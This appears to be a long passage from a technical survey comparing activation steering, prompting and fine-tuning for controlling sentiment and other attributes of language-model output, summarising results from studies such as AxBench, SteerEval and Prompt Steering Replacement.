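| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 | 3.10 | 4.10 |

The disgust score nearly followed the predicted S-curve. The first step added 0.03 points, raising λ from 0.20 to 0.25 added 1.33, and the next step added 0.06 while clarity dropped by more than a point. The joy score started at 2.57 because the unsteered answers were already cheerful. It peaked at 4.63 at λ = 0.30 and then fell to 3.83. The sadness score rose from 1.35 to 3.54.

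Diallo and colleagues recommend strengths around 0.15, because clarity is almost intact there. But at that strength, disgust and fear had reached only about a third of their total increase. For fear, 0.25 seems better, because fear rises by 3.2 points while clarity falls by 0.6. The recommended 0.15 is best read as a cautious limit for this model when all layers are steered.

Steering hardly changed the ratings for surprise, which went from 1.47 to 1.18. Raters also disagreed about surprise, with a reliability of 0.28 for the average of ten raters, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the other emotions. A shortage of examples can't explain the weak effect, because the data had seven times as many comments for surprise as for fear. Yong and colleagues did manage to steer surprise, raising its score from 72 to 89 out of 100 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using vectors from neutral and emotional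 answers to the same scenario. However, GPT-4o assigned their scores, and their scenarios were written to suit the emotion.

Two statistics in the study's abstract are easy to misread. The abstract gives effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise in a sentence about steering strength, but in the analysis these numbers measure how much the ratings depended on which emotion the researchers had targeted. The corresponding effects of steering strength (λ) are 0.291, 0.113 and 0.043. The abstract also reports a correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of quality, but in the results section that figure is the average of six correlations for ratings of emotional intensity, which range from 0.985 for disgust to 0.157 for surprise. Human and automatic ratings of comprehensibility started to fall at about the same steering strength. The language model that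 produced the automatic ratings had also written the texts.

Clarity ratings also don't show whether steering has changed the content. When asked about a typical family's day in the 1980s, the unsteered model described spaghetti and board games. When steered toward anger at λ = 0.2, the model wrote a clear account of parents who couldn't afford a washing machine or new clothes for their children.

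### Summaries that invent good news

Such changes are easier to detect in a summary, because it can be checked against its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models as they summarized messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For each attribute (sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity), they computed a steering vector as a difference of means from 100 contrasting pairs and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

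Sentiment moved steadily in the intended direction as the steering strength λ changed. On Llama 8B, the overlap with human reference summaries stayed about the same for λ between −1.5 and 1.5, then fell outside that range. Across all models, quality dropped substantially once λ went beyond 2 in either direction. The models first made up facts that suited the attribute, such as happy events that the article didn't mention, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their quality declined. Steering sentiment led to more made-up facts than steering readability, presumably because a summary can use simpler words without changing the events.

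Braun and colleagues also compared steering with prompts that asked for an optimistic or pessimistic summary. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama summarized news, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with the optimistic one. Steering gave 0.20 at λ = 1 and 0.79 at λ = 2, so raising λ from 1 to 2 increased sentiment about twice as much as raising it from 0 to 1. The pessimistic prompt and steering at λ = −1 both gave −0.30. Larger models responded about equally well to prompts and steering, and prompting had almost no effect on text quality.

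Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the best balance between control and text quality because it needed less steering strength. With the prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached a sentiment of about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed about 1.5. When the target was topic, however, the combination reduced the quality of a Qwen model's summaries more than steering alone did at the same strength (λ), especially above 1. All of these results rest on automatic scores, which Braun and colleagues warn may miss subtle fabrications.

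### Aiming at an exact sentiment

If steering strength worked like a dial, a user could also ask for a specific amount of sentiment. *SENSESHIFT* tests this by having models replace one sentence in a story or review with a new one whose VADER score should match a target between −1 and 1. The reviews come from the large 2015 Yelp collection, not the style-transfer sentences. The researchers varied the steering baseline's multiplier with the target. The error in the table is the average distance between the target and the new sentence's score.

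| System | Stories: error | Stories: correlation | Reviews: error | Reviews: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompted | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steered | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned with sentiment tokens | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 120-billion-parameter model, prompted | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| *SENSESHIFT* (0.4 billion parameters) | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

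Steering failed almost completely. If the targets were spread evenly, a system that always wrote a neutral sentence would have an error of about 0.5, slightly lower than the steered model's. Steering two other small models worked no better.

The comparison favours the trained systems, because VADER both labelled their training data and scored the results. The published description also gives no formula for turning a target into a multiplier. If sentiment follows an S-curve whose position depends on the surrounding text, a multiplier proportional to the target would miss most targets even with a good vector. Still, the small Gemma did no better when the target was in its prompt, so the model itself may be part of the problem. Prompted models in general have trouble producing different degrees of sentiment. GPT-4o mini's story endings scored much the same whether the prompt asked for a positive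 or a very positive ending.

### Damage outside the steered text

A steered model may still write fluently but lose other abilities. Raj looked for the strongest usable setting of Contrastive Activation Addition for steering seven behaviours in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included flattery of the user (sycophancy), refusal and hallucination, but not sentiment. Raj limited how many percentage points the model could lose on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, chose each strength within that limit, then checked the choice on new questions.

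With a limit of one point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had no usable strength. Of the other 24, only 9 both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. The one-point results may overstate the damage, because Raj counted a loss as possible unless the data ruled it out.

Abilities that the limit didn't cover declined more. At the three-point setting, accuracy on school math problems fell by 10 points on average, although most individual drops were within the margin of error for a 64-question test. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and the increase in loss had a correlation of 0.82 with relative strength.

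Raj took the steering strengths from multiple-choice questions, and they didn't always work in free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction.

### Explanations for uneven steering

Some of the unevenness in steering's effects has simple causes. A text that starts near the flat end of an S-curve will barely respond to steering that transforms another text. Factual questions also leave little room for sentiment. Other failures suggest a problem with the vector, the model's training or the way the model represents concepts.

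One proposal is that steering works poorly when the positive and negative examples overlap in activation space, because the difference between their activations would then be a poor guide to the attribute. The evidence conflicts, however. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that linked clearer separation to more reliable steering and another, by Bas and Novak, in which separation did not consistently predict the outcome.

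Safety training may explain why some attributes are harder to steer. In the summaries, toxicity appeared only at strengths of about 2 and above, where the text was already breaking down, whereas sentiment changed at much lower strengths. Braun and colleagues attribute this difference to training against toxic output. Comparing the models with their versions from before that training would test the idea directly.

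They attribute the loss of quality to steering moving activations far from anything the model encountered in training. As a remedy, they tried skipping steering whenever an activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the loss of quality, which supports their explanation, but it also weakened the steering effect.

The cylindrical representation hypothesis of Gao and colleagues explains why the same vector can work on one text and fail on another. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A model that represents more concepts than that must let some of them overlap, so a push toward one also moves others. For a particular text, let $v_d$ be the difference between its activation with and without an instruction to express the concept. Any steering vector then splits into two parts:

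$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + v_{\perp}$$

The first part runs along $v_d$, the axis of an imagined cylinder, and moves the text toward the concept. The second part is perpendicular to the axis and can strengthen the concept or favour competing ones, depending on its direction around the cylinder. The helpful directions differ from text to text, and according to the hypothesis they cannot be inferred from $v_d$.

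Gao and colleagues tested three consequences on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 100 concepts:

- Shrinking $v_{\perp}$ should delay both the concept and the breakdown of the text as λ rises. Both happened.
- The ease of steering should depend on the angle between $v$ and $v_d$ through a particular formula. The best fit had a single clear peak, as predicted, but the researchers searched over the formula's exponents to find it.
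- Texts with similar $v_d$ should not necessarily need similar strengths. The correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The first result shows that the off-axis part does more than add noise, but it has a simpler explanation than a cylinder. A $v_d$ from a single text is a noisy estimate of the concept, and a steering vector averaged over many examples may contain parts of the concept that this estimate misses. Removing those parts would delay the concept's appearance even if there were no cylinder. Noisy measurements could equally explain the missing correlation in the third test. The experiments are therefore consistent with the hypothesis but don't rule out these other explanations.

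There is some independent evidence that concepts overlap. Raj found that steering one behaviour tended to move another in the direction predicted by the angle between their vectors, though the correlation was only 0.29. The angle can't fully explain these side effects, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects can differ. When Braun and colleagues steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model toward toxicity, its summaries became more negative, but steering toward negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic.

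## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest form of steering is mathematically a very small form of fine-tuning. A transformer layer contains several linear steps, each of which multiplies an incoming activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a list of numbers $b$, the bias. If a developer adds a steering vector to the result at every token position, the vector can be grouped with the bias:

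$$Wh + b + \lambda v = Wh + (b + \lambda v)$$

Adding $\lambda v$ to the output of a linear step is the same as changing the step's bias from $b$ to $b + \lambda v$. A developer could store the new bias in the model, delete the steering code, and get the same next-token probabilities. Subtracting $\lambda v$ from the stored bias restores the original model. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to describe steering and several kinds of fine-tuning as versions of one operation.

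The identity also holds for vectors added at the end of a whole layer. The feed-forward block ends in a linear step whose output the model adds to the running total, so adding the vector to that step's bias has the same effect. Llama models have no bias there, so a developer would have to add one.

### Where the equivalence ends

A bias acts at every position, so it can't reproduce a vector that acts at only one. In the Yelp rewrites, for example, Subramani and colleagues added their vector to GPT-2 only at the first position. A bias also can't reproduce methods that adapt to the text, such as PPLM, which computes a new adjustment for every token, or GCAV, which computes a steering strength for each input.

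Ordinary fine-tuning is more flexible than adding a constant vector because it changes $W$ as well as $b$. It shifts the output of the linear step by $\Delta W h + \Delta b$, which depends on $h$, so the shift after "the desserts were" can differ from the shift after "the waiter was". A constant vector adds the same shift after both phrases, and any difference in its effect comes from the later layers.

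Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps part of this flexibility at a lower cost. It freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$(W + BA)h + b$$

LoRA trains $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ numbers for a step with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, where $r$ is the rank. For a step with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, like one in the smallest GPT-2, LoRA at rank 8 trains 12,288 numbers. Full fine-tuning of the same step trains 590,592, and a steering vector has 768.

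Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how far small changes to activations can replace small changes to weights. They simplify a layer to $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is the running total and $F(x)$ is the feed-forward block's contribution. Changing the block's last matrix can turn this into $x + 2F(x)$ but cannot change $x$, while multiplying the layer's output by 2 gives $2x + 2F(x)$. Each method can therefore express something that the other cannot, and neither alone gives $2x + F(x)$ in general. Training the weight and activation changes together raised accuracy by up to 3.8% over training either alone, provided that a constraint stopped them from learning the same thing.

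Adila and colleagues also report that steering at the end of each layer came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters. They trained small modules that compute a different shift for each activation, which many researchers would call adapters, so the result doesn't show that a stored sentiment vector is nearly as good as fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) is closer to the identity above because it trains constant vectors. It trains them by rewarding correct final answers and compares them with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

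A developer can also multiply a fine-tuned weight change by a strength $m$, giving $W + m\,\Delta W$. Xu, Wu and colleagues varied this strength for weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. They prepared one answer with the wanted attribute, $A_p$, and one with its opposite, $A_n$, for each question $q$, and measured

$$\log \frac{P(A_p \mid q)}{P(A_n \mid q)}$$

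For all three methods, this preference rose roughly linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. A matching measure of general competence was highest near zero strength and fell on both sides. The S-curves and the loss of quality at high λ are therefore not unique to steering vectors. However, both measures use the probabilities of prepared answers, so they don't show how the generated text would read.

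### How prompts change activations

Like a steering vector, a prompt changes the model's activations. It does so through attention, which carries information from the prompt to later tokens. The amount carried varies by position, whereas a constant steering vector adds the same amount at every position.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe prompting and steering as two ways of changing how strongly a model favours a concept $c$ over its opposite $c'$. For a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

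$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

In their account, steering raises the first term on the right, the model's starting preference, and examples in the prompt raise the second term, the evidence. The two effects add in log-odds, so equal additions don't raise the probability by equal amounts. For example, log-odds of −4 correspond to a probability of 2%. Adding 2 through either steering or examples raises the probability to 12%, and adding 2 through each raises it to 50%.

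They tested this on yes-or-no questions about personas, such as whether the model agrees with a psychopathic statement, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. For steering strengths not used in the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The additive rule would explain why summaries needed a lower λ when Braun and colleagues combined steering with a matching prompt. But choosing between "yes" and "no" is much simpler than writing a summary, so the rule may not hold for summaries.

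Soft prompts are trained by gradient descent, like steering vectors, but they occupy positions before the text and act through attention, like written prompts. Prefix tuning extends this to the intermediate layers by training extra attention keys and values, whereas PPLM alters the keys and values of the existing text. A steering vector takes up no position, and its effect at the layer where it is added doesn't depend on whether any token attends to it. LoRA also takes up no position, but it acts through the weight matrices.

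### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same task, which later researchers also used to test RePS. The model has to answer an everyday instruction while working in an unrelated concept. The concepts come from descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

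The tests cover 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers containing it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary answers. Each steering method ran at 14 strengths on five instructions, and the best strength was then tested on five more. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept, which went before the user's request.

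As in the RePS study, the score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept ($c$), instruction following ($i$) and fluency ($f$):

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank change to activations) | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
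| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Direction of a probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Vector trained on likelihood alone | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

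Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, with most steering methods far behind. Prompting beat LoReFT only on the larger model and was level with it on the smaller one. Full fine-tuning is hard to rank because Wu, Arora and colleagues tested it on only 20 concepts and only on the smaller model. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it acts on activations, so part of the gap between fine-tuning and steering depends on how LoReFT is classified.

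A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. In a separate test of recognising the concepts in text, the two best methods were difference of means (AUC 0.942) and probes (AUC 0.940), but the probe directions steered worse than almost every other method. This may also be a problem for methods such as GCAV, which steer along a probe's direction.

The ranking of the steering methods also depends on how they are trained and tuned. The vector trained on likelihood scored 0.072 at layer 10 of the smaller model, but vectors that Wu, Yu and colleagues later trained on likelihood for their RePS study scored 0.663 at the same layer. RePS itself scored 0.756 there, above prompting's 0.698, but it scored lower than prompting at the other three layers. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a similar case for sparse autoencoders, which came close to LoRA once a supervised procedure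 chose and labelled the features. LoRA itself scored well below prompting, so their result changes the lower half of the ranking more than the top.

AxBench doesn't directly test positive or negative sentiment, so its ranking of methods may not apply to sentiment control. Many of its concepts are tied to particular words, because the automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features tend to describe single tokens.

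### Broad and detailed instructions

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) introduces SteerEval, a test that includes sentiment and has three levels of detail. For sentiment, a level 1 instruction might be to show great enthusiasm, a level 2 instruction to use celebratory emphasis, and a level 3 instruction to include the word "hooray". The test has eight concepts at each level for sentiment, personality and features of language, such as redundancy. Each concept has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing.

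Each question has two answers that differ as little as possible except in the concept. Xu, Xu and colleagues compared prompts without examples, prompts with three example pairs, and steering vectors from difference of means, RePS and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA takes the direction along which activations vary most. They did not test fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 mini rated the concept, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 4, and the table gives the harmonic mean of the three ratings for sentiment.

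| Method | Gemma 2 9B: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Qwen 2.5 7B: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Llama 3.1 8B: level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Prompt | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.94 | 3.03 | 2.68 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 2.69 |
| Prompt with three example pairs | 3.35 | 3.24 | 2.71 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.03 | 3.54 | 3.42 | 3.04 |
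| PCA | 2.01 | 1.75 | 0.00 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 0.03 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 0.03 |
| Difference of means | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.01 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.00 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 2.76 | 2.46 | 1.11 | 2.78 | 2.73 | 0.78 |

Prompting scored higher than steering overall. On Gemma, the two kinds of prompt averaged 3.10 and 3.12 across all domains and levels, while steering averaged 2.56 with RePS and 1.98 with the difference of means. Steering scores dropped sharply on the detailed instructions, while prompting stayed close to 3 at every level. The drop may occur because the two answers in a level 3 pair differ in little more than one word, so their average activations are almost the same.

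Xu, Xu and colleagues point out that steering can match or beat prompting at level 1. This holds more for personality and language than for sentiment. Across the three models and three domains, the best steering method beat the prompt without examples in seven of nine cases. The exceptions were sentiment on Qwen and Llama, and on Gemma, RePS beat the prompt on sentiment by only 0.03. Steering beat prompts with three examples in two cases and tied in one, but never beat them on sentiment.

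This comparison slightly favors steering because the best of three methods was chosen after the scores were known. The vectors also use 70 training pairs per concept, which a prompt without examples does not use.

RePS produced more sentiment than the prompts on Gemma. At level 1, it scored 3.27 for the concept alone, compared with 2.87 and 2.97 for the two prompts. It no longer scored higher than the three-example prompt once the score included fluency and instruction following. Someone who wants extreme enthusiasm and can tolerate weaker answers might still prefer the vector.

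### Imitating a prompt token by token

Prompting's success suggests using it as a model for steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did this with Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR). They measured the effect of a prompt as follows:

1. Give the model a question with an instruction to show some trait, and keep the answer.
2. Run the model on the question, the instruction and that answer, and record the activations at each answer token.
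3. Run it again on the same question and answer without the instruction.
4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first.

The difference is the instruction's push at each token, which was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. For flattery, the push was strongest at punctuation between sentences and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery. A constant vector pushes equally hard at every token.

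PSR keeps one direction $z$ per layer but calculates a separate strength for each token from its activation $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\, \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

The vectors $z$ and $w$ and the number $b$ come from training, and $\alpha$ is an overall strength. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 at the start of a sentence and −1 in the middle of a word, the first token gets a push of $2\alpha z$ and the second gets none. Wherever the push is active, the formula becomes

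$$h_{\text{new}} = (I + \alpha z w^{\top})\,h + \alpha b z$$

which is a weight change of rank 1 plus a bias. PSR is therefore closer to LoRA than to a constant vector.

Training minimises the squared difference between the activations PSR produces and those the prompt produces. For the persona tests, Heyman and Vandeputte kept only coherent answers that showed the trait, so PSR learned only from cases where the prompt had worked. They applied PSR either at one layer or at all layers, and trained constant vectors in the same way for comparison.

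The persona scores in the table measure how strongly the answers displayed a trait, out of 100, averaged over three traits (evil, flattery and hallucination). The researchers first set the steering strength so that the answers were as coherent as those from prompting. The last two columns are AxBench scores at layer 20, or at every layer for the all-layer methods.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: personas | Llama 3.1 8B: personas | Qwen 2.5 7B: personas | Gemma 2 2B: AxBench | Gemma 2 9B: AxBench |
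|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant vector trained to imitate, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant vectors trained to imitate, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |

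PSR at all layers caught up with prompting on both tests and slightly surpassed it. Most of the persona gain came from imitating the prompt at every layer. Constant vectors trained that way beat prompting on two of the three models and PSR on one. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that this works because later layers seem to redistribute the vectors' effect toward the tokens where a prompt would have acted. Varying the strength by token helped more when steering was confined to one layer, at least for personas.

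Another reason PSR won on AxBench is that a stronger language model had written its training answers, so it could learn from better examples than Gemma would have produced from a prompt. The prompting baseline did not use those answers. On the smaller Gemma, PSR also included the concept more often, but its answers were less relevant.

Prompting remained stronger on many precise instructions. In a test of formatting rules on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, prompting followed 85.7% of the rules, compared with 71.9% for PSR applied at all layers and trained on likelihood. The scores were closer on three smaller models. Some rules include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction for "sections" can't specify. Combining PSR with a prompt worked best, and the one-layer version reached 93.1% on the same Gemma and 89.8% on Phi-3 mini, where prompting alone reached 72.5%.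 The combination slightly reduced coherence in most cases.

### Prompted and trained systems on Yelp

Researchers first used very large models to show that prompting could rewrite Yelp sentences. In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (2021), Reif, Ippolito and colleagues used LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Besides ordinary prompts, they tried one with examples of various other rewriting tasks but none of changing sentiment.

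With this prompt, the dialogue version of LaMDA reached a transfer accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 59.1% for a bare instruction and 94.3% for five examples of the actual task. DualRL, which Luo and colleagues had trained on Yelp, reached 85.9% with the same classifier. But LaMDA's BLEU against human rewrites was 10.4, compared with DualRL's 55.1, because LaMDA tended to add information. People rated the two models about equally on a sample of 50 sentences per style, which suggests that BLEU exaggerated the difference. With the bare instruction, LaMDA sometimes failed to rewrite the sentence at all. For example, it might compliment the user's writing when asked to make a remark about an ugly dress more positive.

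Suzgun and colleagues then obtained useful rewrites from much smaller frozen models. They gave each model four examples, generated three candidate rewrites, and chose the one with the highest product of scores for similarity to the source, match with the target sentiment, and fluency. The scores in the next table use their cleaned version of the data. The Style Transformer is another system trained on Yelp sentences. The LaMDA row uses five examples and the model's first answer.

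| System | Accuracy | BLEU against human rewrites | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder, trained | 73% | 7.8 | 18.3 | 217 |
| DeleteAndRetrieve, trained | 90% | 14.7 | 36.4 | 180 |
| DualRL, trained | 88% | 25.9 | 58.9 | 133 |
| Style Transformer, trained | 93% | 22.9 | 52.8 | 223 |
| LaMDA, prompted | 93% | 6.7 | 11.2 | 43 |
| GPT-2 XL, prompted, positive to negative | 87% | 14.8 | 28.7 | 65 |
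| GPT-2 XL, prompted, negative to positive | 72% | 12.0 | 25.3 | 55 |
| GPT-J 6B, prompted, positive to negative | 87% | 23.0 | 47.7 | 80 |
| GPT-J 6B, prompted, negative to positive | 65% | 20.2 | 44.6 | 58 |

The published comparison with trained systems uses only the positive-to-negative results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which makes prompting look better than it was. GPT-J's accuracy averaged 76% over both directions. DualRL, one of the trained systems, changed the sentiment more often than GPT-J and kept more of the original wording, but its output was less fluent as measured by perplexity.

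GPT-J still did far better than the mixture of copied inputs and canned lines that beat most of the autoencoders. At 76% accuracy, that mixture would have a self-BLEU of about 25, while GPT-J averaged 46. The denoising autoencoder, one of the systems that steering matched in 2022, had a self-BLEU of 18.2 at a similar accuracy. These results favour prompting over steering, but GPT-J is about fifty times the size of the GPT-2 model that Subramani and colleagues steered. When Suzgun and colleagues prompted the smallest GPT-2, it often copied the input, so steering may have been the better method for that model.

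The prompted scores also depended on details that a user might not think to test. With four examples, GPT-2 XL averaged 79.5% accuracy when the prompt named the sentiment of both the source and the rewrite, but 52.0% when it described the source only as "not" having the target sentiment. As with PPLM, selecting the best output accounted for much of the accuracy. Choosing among three candidates instead of taking the most likely one raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on positive sentences from 63% to 87%.

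Instruction-tuned models made prompting more dependable. *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek, 2024) compared prompted and fine-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of English sentences from the same group's earlier work, using 400 for fine-tuning. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy, similarity of meaning and self-BLEU. Fine-tuning raised the basic 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 67.7 to 73.4. GPT-3.5, with only a few examples in its prompt, scored 73.7, and the best fine-tuned model in the main comparison, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored 73.8.

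Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek's English ratings don't support their conclusion that people also preferred the fine-tuned models to the prompted ones. On a five-point scale, the prompted 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 4.90 for sentiment, 4.86 for content and 4.88 for fluency. The fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 4.68, 4.90 and 4.86. With only 50 outputs per system, these scores are practically equal. Fine-tuning mattered more for Hindi and Bengali, where most of the open models responded poorly to prompts.

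Fine-tuning still has an advantage when the target is an exact degree of sentiment. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) tests rewrites of Yelp reviews at five levels, from very negative (1) to very positive (5). The average distance from the target was 0.31 for a prompted GPT-4o mini and 0.22 for a fine-tuned model. GPT-4o mini was better at neutral text and kept slightly more of the original wording, but it was too moderate at the extremes, averaging 1.52 for "very negative" against the fine-tuned model's 1.20. These results use five levels, so they can't be compared with accuracies on the two-way sentence set.

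Fine-tuning's advantage over prompting extends to some other styles. *RT-SFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on artificial sentence pairs, made by translating text into German or Chinese and back. The fine-tuned model matched the target style more often than prompting with examples in all four domains tested. In removing toxic language, prompting with five examples succeeded on 79% of sentences, while the fine-tuned versions that were also given relevant examples succeeded on 91% to 94%. Prompting had the higher BLEU on this task, probably because it changed the sentences too little.

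None of these studies tests steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same Yelp test set, so the size of any gap between them on Yelp is unknown. The 2022 steering scores appear only in a plot and come from different sentences than the prompted scores. A fair test would use one current model, test each method on the 1,000 sentences with human rewrites, and tune each method on data outside that set.

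### Practical costs

The methods also differ in what a developer needs in order to use them. In the table, $d$ is the length of an activation.

| | Written prompt | Soft prompt | Steering vector | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | None or a few | A training set | Two prompts to several hundred texts; sometimes many more | 72 answers per concept in AxBench | 72 answers per concept in AxBench |
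| Trained parameters | None | $d$ per vector | None for a difference of means; $d$ per layer if trained | $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ per matrix | All |
| Access needed | Text input only | Input embeddings | Activations | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Added tokens | The length of the prompt | One position per vector | None | None | None |
| Speed in use | Slower with a long prompt | Slower with many vectors | Almost unchanged | Unchanged once merged into the weights | Unchanged |
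| Graded control | Through wording | Not built in | Through λ, but unevenly | By scaling the update | By scaling the update |
| Combining attributes | Ask for both | Train together or combine vectors | Add vectors, which may interfere | Combine adapters, which may interfere | Train on both |

The parameter and token counts follow from the definitions. The speed entries are calculated, since none of these studies times the three methods side by side. A 7-billion-parameter model performs roughly 14 billion operations per token, and adding a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers takes a negligible 131,000 or so more. Unlike the other activation methods, PPLM adds substantial computation because it needs gradients at every token. A 50-token instruction takes about 700 billion operations to process, but a server can do that work once and store the result for later requests.

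The row on combining attributes is the least certain. *From Weights to Activations* rates prompting favourably for combining several kinds of control and finds mixed evidence for steering, but its ratings summarise other studies rather than new measurements. Steering vectors can interfere with each other because concepts overlap in activation space, and LoRA modules can also be hard to combine cleanly. With prompting, a user can request a short, formal and positive answer, although the model may not follow all three instructions equally well.

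A user's text can override a written prompt, but it can't remove a steering vector or a weight change. Fine-tuning can damage abilities or safety training that it wasn't meant to affect. Steering also has side effects, such as the losses in mathematics and knowledge seen at high strengths, but setting λ to zero removes them immediately.

### Choosing a method

A written prompt is the best first choice for getting positive or negative text from an instruction-tuned model, and it is the only option for many customers of hosted services. Prompts with three examples beat every steering vector on sentiment in all three models tested in SteerEval. Konen and colleagues found that a prompt barely changed sentiment, but that result came from one wording on an early model.

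Steering is worth trying when a developer runs the model and needs to change the strength of an attribute without rewriting the prompt, or when a prompt alone has too weak an effect. The persona results support using steering to strengthen a prompt's effect, and the tests of formatting rules support combining the two methods. For sentiment, the evidence for combining them comes mainly from summaries. A difference of means takes the least compute to try, but trained vectors did much better on AxBench and in the persona tests. The case for steering is stronger for models that have not learned to follow instructions, though mostly because small ones respond so poorly to prompts.

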